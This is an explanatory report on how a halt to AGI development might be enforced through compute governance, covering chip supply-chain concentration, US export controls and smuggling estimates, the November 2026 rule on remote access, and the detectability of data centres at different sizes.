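# Halting AGI development: visible hardware, national regulation and agreement between countries

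## What halting AGI development means, and why software seemed impossible to police

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. There is no agreed test for it, so people dispute whether it has already arrived. A halt to AGI development would stop the training and research that produce more capable general AI. Governments would have to enforce it, because competing companies have strong reasons to continue. People could keep using existing AI models.

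People who think governments could enforce a halt point to the hardware involved. Developers build the most capable models with tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, in data centres that use as much electricity as a town. On this view, a determined government could find and close such data centres within its own borders. Binding rival countries to the same rule would be much harder.

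### The basic terms

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. Like nearly all current AI, it is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers called weights. Training is the computation that sets the weights. The computer processes a vast body of text, images or other examples and gradually adjusts the weights to improve the model's predictions. Developers then train the model further to make it more useful. Inference is the computation that runs the finished model for its users, for instance to produce each word of a chatbot's reply.

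One training run takes far more computing than one reply, but replies add up. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) cites estimates from around 2021 of how much AI computing goes to inference, which means running trained models. Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, estimated 80 to 90 per cent, and Amazon's cloud business estimated 90 per cent. A halt to training would therefore leave many AI chips doing permitted work, and an inspector would have to tell that work from forbidden training on the same machines.

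Compute is the computing power used to develop or run AI. Researchers measure a training run by its total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP (floating-point operations), and a chip by how many it performs per second. Nvidia's H100, a data-centre chip that cost about $30,000 in 2025, performs very roughly 10¹⁵ (a million billion) operations a second. Because chips differ in speed, analysts count them in H100-equivalents, so a thousand chips that are each three times as fast as an H100 count as 3,000.

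A training run of 10²⁶ FLOP, larger than any publicly known in early 2024, would take a single H100 about 3,200 years. A cluster of 20,000 H100s, the size of a machine that Amazon announced in 2023, could finish it in about two months at full speed. In practice it would take longer because chips in large clusters spend part of their time waiting for data from each other.

The three technical inputs to AI progress are compute, data (the examples a model learns from) and algorithms (the methods by which it learns). Skilled people supply and combine all three. Better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with less compute, which researchers call algorithmic progress.

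### What would stop and what would keep running

Proposals differ in how much they would stop. One of the widest is *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, an online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, would kill everyone. Nobody knows at what point a more capable model becomes dangerous, so the plan would in effect stop all AI research and development. It would end the manufacture of new AI chips, the use of large numbers of existing chips for new training runs, and research into better algorithms, which governments would make it illegal to publish. Chip factories could still make processors for phones, and owners of ordinary computers would notice little. Services such as ChatGPT could keep running on chips whose location and use inspectors would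 monitor. The supplement describes the plan as a first draft for specialists to criticise.

Keep the Future Human's *How to not build AGI*, by the physicist Anthony Aguirre, would stop less development. Aguirre proposes a cap of 10²⁷ FLOP on the total compute behind any model's output, and a second cap of 10²⁰ FLOP per second on the speed at which a model runs. Development below the caps could continue, with licences and strict legal liability for the riskiest systems. He admits that a cap is imprecise, because compute is a proxy for capability and capability is a proxy for risk. He thinks that unless the cap were quite low, it probably would not prevent an AGI powerful enough to disrupt society. He intends the caps mainly to prevent superintelligence, and relies on the licences and liability for much of the control of AGI.

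Anyone drafting a halt must also decide what happens to safety research. In a 2026 essay, Joe Carlsmith, who works at the AI company Anthropic but was writing in a personal capacity, points out that the usual reason for restraint is to give safety research more time. A stop to nearly all development can halt that research too.

### The argument that nobody could police code

The older objection to all such plans was that AI research needed no special equipment. In 2000 Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, called on humanity to abandon technologies that could lead to machines beyond its control. The law professor John McGinnis (2010), in *Accelerating AI*, replied that no government could make this work. Because AI brings military advantage, countries would give it up only under a global agreement. He thought even nuclear disarmament was beyond the capability of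 international institutions, and an AI agreement would be harder to check because "artificial intelligence research can be done in a garage." A bomb involves relatively few technologies and a lot of infrastructure, whereas strong AI, his term for roughly what others call AGI, might arrive by many routes, and institutions no richer than colleges were already working on it.

McGinnis applied the same point to domestic law. Since the research was so easy to do and so profitable, a country would struggle to enforce a ban even on its own residents, "at least at current levels of technology". He thought that hardware mattered, and he expected a computer to match the capacity of the human brain between 2025 and 2030, but as a result of Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, which makes every computer faster and cheaper. If AGI can be built on hardware that everybody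 buys, nobody can find AGI projects by looking for hardware.

Sotala and Yampolskiy (2015), who surveyed proposals in *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk*, were less sure that software was impossible to police. They reported the argument, made by McGinnis among others, that a country could develop AGI unnoticed far more easily than nuclear weapons. They replied that cutting-edge research tends to need major investments, which even fairly modest surveillance might detect. Their survey also included an early version of the hardware argument. The writer Gwern Branwen had observed that Moore's law depended on a small number of expensive chip factories, which would be easy to regulate and impossible to develop in secret. Sotala and Yampolskiy supported regulation in general, but recognized that it required agreement among many countries and effective enforcement within each, and that a single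 country's refusal might lead to catastrophe. They rejected giving up AGI altogether because they found no precedent for humanity permanently abandoning a comparable general-purpose technology.

In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence Systems*, the lawyer Matthew Scherer (2016) explained in more detail why AI research might escape regulators. It could be discreet, needing little visible infrastructure, and diffuse, with contributors scattered across countries. It could be discrete, with people designing the components separately and without coordinating. And it could be opaque, since outsiders often cannot inspect how a system works. His example was scikit-learn, a free library of machine-learning code. On one day in April 2015, nine people made nineteen changes to it, and those who listed a location were in Switzerland, France, the United States and India. Scherer thought McGinnis had overstated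 the resources required, since anyone with a modern computer and an internet connection could contribute. Even large firms could move the work abroad if the rules at home became too intrusive.

He still concluded that regulation should be possible, because large companies were already driving the field (Google had bought the British AI company DeepMind for $500 million in 2014) and regulators can find large companies. He added that if computing power turned out to be crucial, governments and big corporations might be the only ones able to build strong AI for many years. But he thought an AI treaty was unlikely unless countries first had their own regulatory systems or came to a strong consensus that AI posed a catastrophic global risk.

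### What very large training runs changed

Scherer's condition has been met. According to Sastry and colleagues, the compute used in notable training runs doubled about every six months after 2010 and grew 350-million-fold in thirteen years. Cheaper hardware accounts for little of that growth. The computing power a dollar buys in AI chips doubled only every two to two and a half years, which is about a 40- to 90-fold increase over thirteen years. Most of the rest came from developers buying more chips and running them together as one machine.

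AI companies spent this money because their results kept improving. Researchers had found that a model's error on its training task falls along a smooth and fairly predictable curve as the compute, data and number of weights grow. These relationships are called scaling laws. The computer scientist Rich Sutton drew a broader lesson from the field's history since the 1950s, that simple methods able to use ever more compute tend to beat methods into which people build their own knowledge by hand. Scaling laws are imperfect forecasts, because a model's skill at a particular task can jump unexpectedly and a better algorithm can shift the whole curve. But they were reliable enough to justify very large investments, which someone working in a garage cannot match. According to If Anyone Builds It, by August 2025 the largest AI data centres held hundreds of thousands of chips, and training one of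 the most powerful models took months on such chips.

### Four properties of compute

Sastry and colleagues argue that compute is easier to govern than the other inputs to AI development because it can be detected, withheld and measured, and because few companies produce it.

Detection is the simplest of these. A large AI cluster contains tens of thousands of chips, can draw as much power as tens of thousands of American homes, and stands in a building that may cover several football fields, whereas a data set or an algorithm fits on a disk. However, a state could put a data centre underground or inside another industrial site, and finding a data centre does not reveal what its chips are computing.

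Compute is excludable, meaning that someone can keep others from using it. Whoever holds a chip can refuse access or disconnect its power, and nobody else can use capacity that one user is occupying. But once inventors publish an algorithm, anyone can copy it almost for free, even if the original is taken down. In the 1970s the US government tried and failed to restrict access to RSA, an encryption method.

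Regulators can also count chips, and each type has known specifications, such as its speed, its memory and how fast it exchanges data with other chips. An official can use the count and the specifications to work out whether a cluster could complete a training run of a given size in a given time, with the same arithmetic that gives two months for 10²⁶ FLOP on 20,000 H100s. Data and algorithms are harder to measure, and researchers' talent is harder still.

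The last property concerns supply. A few companies dominate the design and manufacture of advanced AI chips, whereas training data can come from almost anywhere, including the open internet. Sastry and colleagues scored each input, and the trained model that comes out at the end, by their own judgement:

| | Detectable | Excludable | Quantifiable | Concentrated supply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | High | High | High | High |
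| Data | Low | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Algorithms | Low | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Talent | Medium | Medium | Low | Medium |
| Trained model | Low | Medium | Low | High |

Once trained, a model is software that thieves or insiders can copy, and running one copy takes perhaps a few dozen chips, whereas training took thousands. The hardware argument therefore rebuts McGinnis only on the making of new frontier models. It hardly applies to copies of existing models, or to small specialised models that may be dangerous in a single field.

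Controlling hardware does less to restrict research into algorithms, which the broadest proposals would also stop. For that research, *If Anyone Builds It* relies on older tools such as laws against dangerous experiments and publications, and a taboo among scientists. The book estimates that hundreds or low thousands of people have the necessary skills, but acknowledges that a conservative estimate could be much higher because the world has tens of millions of software engineers.

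### The claim in two parts

The AI researcher David Krueger told a Canadian parliamentary committee that people used to think there was no real way to regulate AI because it was software and "anybody could do it on their laptop in their garage" (openparliament.ca). Now, he said, AI systems require hundreds of millions or billions of dollars and extremely specialised hardware, which he called "the main point for intervention for international regulation of AI". Krueger wanted development to stop immediately, and he favoured doing this by no longer making the chips or maintaining the factories that produce them. He thought technical checks on how people use chips would be more complicated and less robust. He called international regulation absolutely critical but did not compare its difficulty with that of domestic law.

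Carlsmith is "comparatively optimistic about domestic regulation", though "still fairly pessimistic in a more absolute sense", and he finds the harder questions at the international level. He reasons that every country already has a government that makes and enforces rules, and that one of the basic jobs of a state is to solve coordination problems that private companies will not solve among themselves. A company that slows down alone may lose its place to a competitor, but a law can slow both. Carlsmith thinks it reasonable to ask AI companies for safety evidence at least as detailed as regulators now require for nuclear power or commercial flight.

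No comparable authority has power over countries. Carlsmith is unsure the world should want one, since a global monopoly on force would bring its own dangers. Foreign competition also complicates the case for restraint at home. Still, he does not think the problem is hopeless. He cites the Chemical Weapons Convention and the inspectors of the International Atomic Energy Agency as models, considers the narrow chip supply chain a significant source of leverage, and argues that two rivals may each prefer to go slowly if the other does.

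Aguirre's Keep the Future Human also treats a ban on the most dangerous development as an international matter, because a developer can generally get around a local ban by moving. He is more hopeful about verification. He argues that once governments set a legal limit, they could verify compliance with the cooperation of only a handful of large companies, without intrusive surveillance. This bears on whether one country could check on another, but it does much less to settle whether the United States and China would each decide against building superintelligence, which Aguirre makes a precondition of any agreement, or who would act if one of them later broke it.

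## Chip production: few makers and countable output

A government that wanted to count new AI chips or stop their production would have to deal with only a handful of companies in a few countries.

### From lithography machine to data centre

A foundry is a company that manufactures chips to other companies' designs. It prints circuits with light onto discs of silicon called wafers. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes, using mirrors from the German company Zeiss. The Dutch government licenses ASML's exports and could stop deliveries. That would limit growth over several years but would not cut output at once, because the factories would keep using the machines they have. If ASML also withheld spare parts and engineers, output would fall sooner.

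*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a paper from the campaign group Existential Risk Observatory, notes that TSMC in Taiwan fabricates almost all advanced logic, the part of a chip that does the arithmetic. Taiwan's government could close those factories. The United States also has leverage, because it claims authority over some foreign goods that depend on American technology. A wafer spends roughly three months or more in the factory, so a ban on starting new wafers would take about that long to reduce output, but a ban on shipments would work immediately.

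AI chips have high-bandwidth memory (HBM) next to the logic, in stacks of memory chips that feed it data very quickly. The only producers at scale are SK Hynix and Samsung, both South Korean, and the American company Micron. How soon a cut-off would hurt a chipmaker depends on how much memory it has stored. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer, will produce less than 4 per cent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and that this figure could fall to around 1 per cent by 2028 without foreign memory.

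Advanced packaging then joins logic and memory into one unit. TSMC also dominates this step with its CoWoS process, and Koopmanschap and Barten see no alternative at comparable scale or yield. Stopping packaging would probably take effect sooner than stopping any other manufacturing step, because finished logic and memory would pile up with nobody able to combine them in quantity.

The designers who place the orders are also few. Voronoi's *Ranked* gives their shipments for the last quarter of 2025 as 2.96 million H100-equivalents for Nvidia, 976,000 for Google, 226,000 for AMD, 221,000 for Amazon and 132,000 for Huawei. The first four are American, so a US rule would have covered about 97 per cent of that total. Such a rule can affect shipments within days. TSMC and Samsung began to pause shipments to ByteDance, Baidu and Chinese phone makers after a new US rule on 16 November 2026, according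 to a Financial Times report cited eight days later in ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*.

After a halt to sales, chips already shipped would keep arriving in data centres for a while. Sellers had shipped about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, but *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)*, an Epoch AI newsletter, estimates that about 16 million were in operation, assuming that installation takes three months. A ban on sales alone at that point would have let the other 4 million come into use.

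### Why new chips are easier to track than old ones

In the tracking system Koopmanschap and Barten describe, inspectors would register each AI chip at the factory and follow it through testing, packaging and installation in a monitored building. Governments would by default refuse transfers outside that system, and would halt any factory that inspectors could not track. If this failed, they could still close the few factories that matter. There is no comparable way to control a chip that left the factory three years ago, which its owner may have resold or moved abroad.

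In *The Closing Window* (2026), Peter Barnett also considers tracking new production "considerably easier" than tracking chips that companies have already sold and distributed. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded.

Chip output can also be checked by counting components. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) estimates how much advanced logic, memory and packaging the leading designers consume. It compares the components that a quarter's chips should have needed with the total supply, adjusting for the time each component spends in manufacturing. Inspectors with access to factory records could make the same comparison more precisely, and would have reason to ask questions if a packaging plant used more memory than its declared output required.

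Rapid growth in computing power would help a register that started early. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. At that rate, chips sold in the latest twelve months make up about 60 per cent of all the computing power sold to date, and those sold in the latest two years about 84 per cent. A register of new chips would therefore cover most of the world's AI compute within a year, even if nobody found the older ones. But this depends on continued production, and if a halt stopped it on the day the register opened, every existing chip would still have to be found. Barnett adds that percentages can mislead, since a small fraction of a very large stock may be enough for a forbidden training run.

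### Who owned the chips at the end of 2025

Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI's count of 20.2 million AI chips worldwide. Epoch traced 15.7 million of them to named owners outside China. Chinese companies owned 1.12 million, and the other 3.36 million belonged to smaller known companies and unknown owners.

These figures are H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, although the paper calls them chips. For that date, the newsletter's total is about 20 million H100-equivalents, and *Weekly*, from a newsletter on the chip industry, gives 1.16 million for Chinese companies. Inspectors would have fewer physical chips to find, because many newer chips each count as two or more H100s. In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom shipped about 800,000 of Google's AI chips, which together had the computing power of 2 million H100s.

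Epoch AI also found that five American companies held 71 per cent of the total, which gives roughly this division:

| Owner | H100-equivalents, end of 2025 |
|---|---|
| Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle | about 14.3 million |
| Other companies that Epoch AI names | about 1.4 million |
| Chinese companies | 1.12 million |
| Smaller or unknown owners | 3.36 million |

The total has grown much larger since then. Epoch AI last updated its sales data on 24 November 2026. If sales followed the 2.5-fold trend all year, the stock would reach about 50 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2026.

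The census is estimated from company accounts, analysts and press reports. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* says that most of its ranges span a factor of about two, and it covers only the five largest designers. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* records who owns chips, but not where they are or who uses them. A chip that Anthropic rents from Amazon counts as Amazon's, and the Chinese figure omits smuggled chips. These gaps are serious for a halt because inspectors would need to know where the chips are. The 3.36 million in the last row would be the hardest to find.

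### US export controls up to late 2026

The largest existing test of control through hardware is the American effort to keep advanced AI chips out of China. Unlike a halt, it aims to slow one rival while American companies carry on. In October 2022 the Commerce Department began requiring licences to export advanced chips to China, and a year later it tightened the limits. In December 2024 its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added high-bandwidth memory and more chipmaking equipment to the controls and extended its authority over goods made outside the United States, according to the law firm Covington's *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024).

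Foundries were another weak point, because a Chinese designer could order chips through a front company. WireScreen's *GPU & AI Compute Intelligence* cites a Reuters report that TSMC could face a fine of $1 billion or more over silicon that ended up in Huawei's Ascend AI chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) set out extra customer checks for foundries and packaging companies.

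Since then the US has both tightened and loosened its controls. In April 2025 it restricted the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed to fit the earlier rules. It lifted that restriction in July, but China then limited H20 imports itself. In January 2026 President Trump approved sales of the H200 to China, though exporters still need a licence for each sale. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) describes the H200, which is well suited to large-scale training, as about six times as powerful as the H20.

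### Smuggled and unreported chips

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), the most thorough public estimate of chip smuggling, puts the total that reached China by the end of 2025 at 660,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90 per cent range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central figure is about 3 per cent of the world's AI compute at the time, but roughly a third of China's.

Epoch estimated the number of chips smuggled into China in two ways. First, it added up the cases reported in indictments and investigative journalism, which came to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, and adjusted for false allegations and undiscovered cases to get about 530,000. Second, it multiplied the number of Chinese dealers by the volume each was likely to handle, and got about 700,000. The weakest input is the share of smuggling that comes to light. Epoch assumed about a quarter, partly by analogy with tax evasion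 and corporate fraud, and allowed a range of 10 to 80 per cent. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, had earlier estimated about 140,000 chips for 2024 alone, also with a very wide range (CNAS, 2025).

Two cases account for most of the known volume. US prosecutors charged several employees of the server maker Supermicro with diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia-based servers to an intermediary that sent them on to China. The indictment explicitly states that $510 million worth arrived. In the other case, according to Bloomberg's reporting, which Epoch uses, the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but Nvidia could account for only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Megaspeed said in December 2025 that there was "no evidence" of illicit exports, according to AP's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang resigns after his affair raises national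 security concerns*. Tom's Hardware's *US government confirms criminal investigation into Singapore company* reports that in November 2026 the Justice and Commerce Departments confirmed a criminal investigation. By then US authorities had charged 17 people in six chip-smuggling investigations.

Honest national reporting would expose some of this trade. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch AI considers the gap consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. Malaysia plans to make data centres disclose their chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). But Barnett expects that some governments would refuse to let anyone count the chips in their military data centres, and that countries anticipating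 a ban might stockpile chips before it began.

### Rented chips and the rule of 16 November 2026

Chinese companies can also use advanced chips without importing them by renting time in foreign data centres, which was generally legal until November 2026. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on China and technology, estimates that rented machines supply about a fifth of China's AI compute. Among clusters large enough to train the most advanced models, the share is about a third, equivalent to roughly 1.2 million H100s. Epoch AI tracks overseas sites linked to Chinese tenants, and nearly all of their capacity is in three data centres in Johor, southern Malaysia.

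The House Select Committee on China had asked Congress to let BIS control cloud access in the same way as exports (*Select Committee Investigation Reveals China's History of AI Chip Smuggling*). On 16 November 2026, BIS used its existing power over the chips themselves to restrict this access. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), anyone who supplies advanced American-controlled chips to a foreign data centre now needs a licence if they know that the centre gives, or will give, Chinese companies access to more than a set amount of computing. The rule also covers access by companies from Russia, Iran and other restricted countries. If a data centre with no such customers takes them on later, its operator must get permission for the chips it already has.

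The limit is about 750 H100s, and linked data centres count as one. A cluster of that size would need more than four years for a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP. Operators that already serve Chinese customers above the limit have 90 days from 19 November, when the rule took effect, to obtain a licence.

BIS also began to require licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which it considers likely smuggling routes. Exports to roughly 40 other countries already needed licences, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). Subsidiaries of American companies are exempt from the new requirement if the exporter reports the shipments. Foundries and packaging companies now need a licence to hand over certain advanced chips unless the US government has approved the designer or the designer qualifies as authorised. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The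 Cloud* (2026) predicts that this rule will immediately disrupt some designers, including Israeli ones.

The rule does not cover data centres inside the United States, so a Chinese company could still rent chips in Virginia. It also exempts computing used only for commercial recommender systems, which choose the videos or products that people see. The company that runs the two largest Johor sites earns 69 per cent of its revenue from a customer that ChinaTalk believes is ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, and BIS will have to decide how much of that work is recommendation. In ChinaTalk's model, each additional tenth of China's rented compute that the rule stops would delay China's frontier compute by slightly more than a month by the end of 2028. It is unclear whether BIS will enforce the rule, and ChinaTalk became less confident that it will after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned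 over a scandal connected with Megaspeed and then returned after pressure from Trump.

### China's own chips

China can make AI chips without foreign permission, but it can't make many, and they aren't as good as the best. David Feith writes in a Hudson Institute piece that Nvidia's leading chips are five to eight times more powerful than Huawei's. He cites estimates from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that Huawei will make the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 of Nvidia's B300 chips in 2026, about 1 to 2 per cent of the 6.89 million for the United States. Chinese factories have no EUV machines and too little high-bandwidth memory.

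*What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) uses satellite images and public documents to show the shortage at one of China's largest AI data centres. The centre has about 7 per cent of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee and the world's largest, and Cottier and Bye expect it to remain far behind until at least 2028.

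For a halt, who controls Chinese chip production matters more than how weak it is. The United States, the Netherlands and Taiwan can deny Chinese factories better equipment, but only China's government can close them. Huawei shipped the equivalent of 132,000 H100s in the last quarter of 2025, more than six times the number needed for a two-month training run of 10²⁶ FLOP, although TSMC may have made some of the silicon in those chips.

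### What the controls have and have not prevented

The controls have kept China's supply of compute small. Epoch AI's analysis of customs records suggests that since 2022 about 72 per cent of AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, including China's own chips. The controls do not explain all of that gap, because American companies would have outspent Chinese ones anyway. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) argues that the controls have "substantially slowed" China, even though for years officials took months to close known loopholes.

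US export controls have not kept Chinese developers away from the frontier. A study by the Institute for Progress, summarised in Russian in ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*, found that the United States had about sixteen times as much compute for training, yet the best Chinese models trailed by only about six and a half months. One reason is distillation, the training of a model on a stronger model's outputs, which requires less compute than training from scratch. Another is that Chinese laboratories do get good chips. ChinaTalk reports an analysis by Will DePue, formerly of OpenAI, which found signs that six leading models from four Chinese laboratories used Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips. The laboratories could only have rented or smuggled those chips.

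According to RAND, export controls affect a whole industry more easily than one training run. A country short of chips will struggle to serve hundreds of millions of users and run thousands of experiments, but it can still gather enough for a few large projects. This is a problem for a halt, which would have to prevent those projects.

There are reasons, however, to expect a halt inside a country to work better. Selling smuggled American chips is legal in China, so US officials can police only one end of the trade. Nvidia lobbied for looser limits, and the US government has repeatedly changed what it forbids. A government enforcing a halt at home could inspect buildings, cut off power and prosecute buyers. If China sincerely agreed to a halt, Chinese police could also close the dealers' market.

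### Whether the concentration will last

Today's narrow supply chain may not last. If dozens of companies in many countries could make AI chips, inspectors would have far more factories to watch, and some would be under governments that refused entry.

More designers now compete with Nvidia, but this has changed little because most depend on the same foundry and the same three memory makers. China's attempt to build a separate supply chain matters more. Huawei says its Ascend 960DT training chip will arrive in early 2027, three quarters ahead of schedule. Critics of export controls argue that the controls encourage such efforts, and that selling China more American chips would keep it dependent. The Institute for Progress replies that Beijing will use procurement rules and restrictions on foreign chips to maintain demand for domestic ones, whatever Washington does. If so, the controls gain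 time without causing much of the competition that will eventually make them ineffective.

A new way to make good AI chips without enormous factories could do more damage to chip controls. Barnett thinks this is unlikely soon, because chipmaking is among the most complex industrial processes ever developed and new methods have taken decades to mature.

Koopmanschap and Barten judge that a factory for frontier AI chips is too large and complicated to build secretly today. But if a dangerous model eventually needed far less compute, older and simpler chips might be enough, and a smaller hidden factory could supply them. They argue that even this factory would be bigger and easier to find than the data centre it supplied, so inspectors would lose the ability to detect hidden data centres first.

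## Finding data centres

Tracking new chips would not reveal where the older ones are. To find those, a government would have to look for the buildings that house them, which is fairly easy for the largest data centres and gets much harder for smaller ones.

### What gives a large data centre away

A server with eight H100s can draw 10.2 kilowatts, according to *Compute at Scale*, a survey of the data centre industry (Pilz and Heim, 2023). Ten thousand H100s therefore need about 13 megawatts, roughly as much as 13,000 American homes, and nearly all of it turns into heat. They draw this power day and night, whereas most commercial buildings use much less after closing time. Smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines also have steady loads, so a steady load doesn't prove that a site is an AI data centre.

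A data centre's cooling equipment is usually visible from above. Epoch AI's *Methodology*, which explains how the research group compiles its public catalogue of AI data centres, lists three features that together distinguish a data centre from a warehouse or factory: cooling units with large fans, a row of backup generators, and an electrical substation. Epoch can also estimate a site's power from its cooling equipment. At a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, it counted seven cooling towers with two fans each and calculated a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW, almost exactly the figure in a permit document. Its estimates of the power available to the computers are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80 per cent of the time.

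Building and running a large site also creates records. Backup generators usually burn diesel, so in the United States the owner normally needs an air-quality permit, and the application may include the address, the owner's name and even blueprints. The owner must also buy transformers, chillers and networking equipment, often from suppliers with long waiting lists, and hire round-the-clock guards. Epoch AI estimates that a large AI data centre costs about $38 billion for each gigawatt (1,000 MW) its computers can draw. At that rate even a 10 MW site would cost about $380 million, which is difficult to spend without involving banks, contractors and suppliers.

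Researchers combine these clues. Epoch first heard of Amazon data centres in Mississippi from the *New York Times*, then learned that some were in Madison County. Satellite images of the county showed a large area of freshly cleared land with new buildings, and Epoch confirmed the find by comparing the buildings with an Amazon data centre it had already identified in Indiana.

Epoch AI's catalogue covers 96 sites, whose computers can draw 15.1 gigawatts in total. Epoch estimates that these sites held 46 per cent of the world's working AI compute on 3 December 2026, with a 90 per cent range from 30 to 79 per cent. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* put the figure at 15 per cent in November 2025. A government with access to confidential records should be able to find more sites than Epoch, which works mostly from public sources. But Epoch looks for the biggest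 sites first, and the computers at those in its catalogue can draw an average of about 157 megawatts (MW) per site. It acknowledges that the many data centres below 100 MW could together hold a significant amount of AI compute.

Satellite images are also better for following known sites than for finding unknown ones. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, by an analyst who had contributed to Epoch's catalogue, concludes that this is true even of very large data centres, because their buildings can look too generic to recognise without a tip. Smaller data centres may occupy existing offices or industrial buildings and show none of the usual signs.

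### Why hidden capacity is the weak point

Koopmanschap and Barten examine what would happen to an international agreement as the amount of compute needed to break it falls. They start from the principle that inspectors must control every collection of chips large enough to violate the agreement. Inspectors must therefore keep monitored chips within the rules, prevent new chips from being diverted, and find chips that the authorities do not know about. Koopmanschap and Barten sorted the measures in eight published proposals by these tasks and found that the proposals concentrate on chips that are already monitored.

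Monitored chips are the easiest to control. Inspectors could work on site, install tamper-proof cameras, measure the chips' power use and network traffic, and rerun a sample of the declared computations to check the results. If they still had doubts, they could switch off the power to the whole building. Because inspectors would watch each chip individually, a smaller forbidden run would be no harder to stop in principle, but policing smaller runs would take more work because more owners would have enough chips to break the rules.

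New chips are also manageable, because inspectors could track them from the factory.

Inspectors must also find the chips that companies bought before the agreement and never declared. If no new chips can escape monitoring, they have to do this only once, at the start. But smaller data centres give off weaker signals and are harder to tell apart from ordinary buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore expect the search for hidden capacity to fail before the other two tasks do. Inspectors would then be monitoring only the computers that owners had declared.

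They recommend that researchers continue working on detection, tracking and monitoring rather than mainly on detection, because progress on detection may be harder to achieve than on the other two.

### From 100,000 chips down to 100

Koopmanschap and Barten compare sites of four sizes, assuming roughly 1 MW per 1,000 H100-equivalents. The last column below shows the largest training run each site could finish in 116 days at the nominal speed of 10¹⁵ operations a second per chip.

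| H100-equivalents | Power | What an observer could see from outside | Largest run in 116 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | about 100 MW | A large industrial site with extensive cooling and power equipment | 10²⁷ FLOP |
| 10,000 | about 10 MW | Cooling equipment that is unusually large for the building | 10²⁶ FLOP |
| 1,000 | about 1 MW | Chillers like those on a hospital, hotel or supermarket | 10²⁵ FLOP |
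| 100 | about 0.1 MW | Nothing distinctive | 10²⁴ FLOP |

A site with 100,000 H100-equivalents is easy to detect. Pilz and Heim estimated in 2023 that the world had only 110 to 225 data centres of any kind above 100 MW, so analysts could examine each one. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) also describes a site of this size as "likely detectable".

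At 10,000, the best clue is a small building with a lot of cooling equipment. The computers would fit into about 2,000 square metres, less than a third of a football pitch, but would need cooling towers or large chillers. A big array of towers would stand out because few small buildings have any. In the United States, 3 per cent of commercial buildings smaller than about 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43 per cent of larger ones.

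A data centre's electricity use would narrow the search but not complete it. Pilz and Heim estimate, with 70 per cent confidence, that there are 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 MW worldwide. They based this on the numbers that large technology companies report and checked it against the industry's total power consumption. They expect their counts to miss many company-owned data centres and many in China. The estimate is also more than three years old, and Epoch's catalogue shows how much has been built since. An inspector working from electricity records would also have to rule out other heavy users, including 137 cryptocurrency mines that the US government has identified.

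At 1,000, a site typically uses air-cooled chillers, long boxes on the roof or beside the building, like those at many hospitals, hotels and offices. Koopmanschap and Barten could only put the number of data centres above 1 MW between about 1,325 and 30,000, because Pilz and Heim gave no separate estimate for that size. At 100, the installation would fit in a 12-metre container and need only the kind of air conditioning found on 43 per cent of American commercial buildings. Millions of ordinary businesses use as much electricity as it would.

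The evidence for putting the limit near 10,000 comes largely from one experiment. The AI researcher Joshua Clymer built a classifier to distinguish data centres from other buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten report that it recognised every data centre above 10 MW in his sample and missed all four below that size, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW. Four misses are too few to show where detection fails, and the sample included no data centres between 3.2 and 10 MW.

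A classifier that recognises known data centres might also raise many false alarms when used to search a whole country. If it wrongly flagged 1 per cent of a million buildings, inspectors would have to rule out 10,000 buildings.

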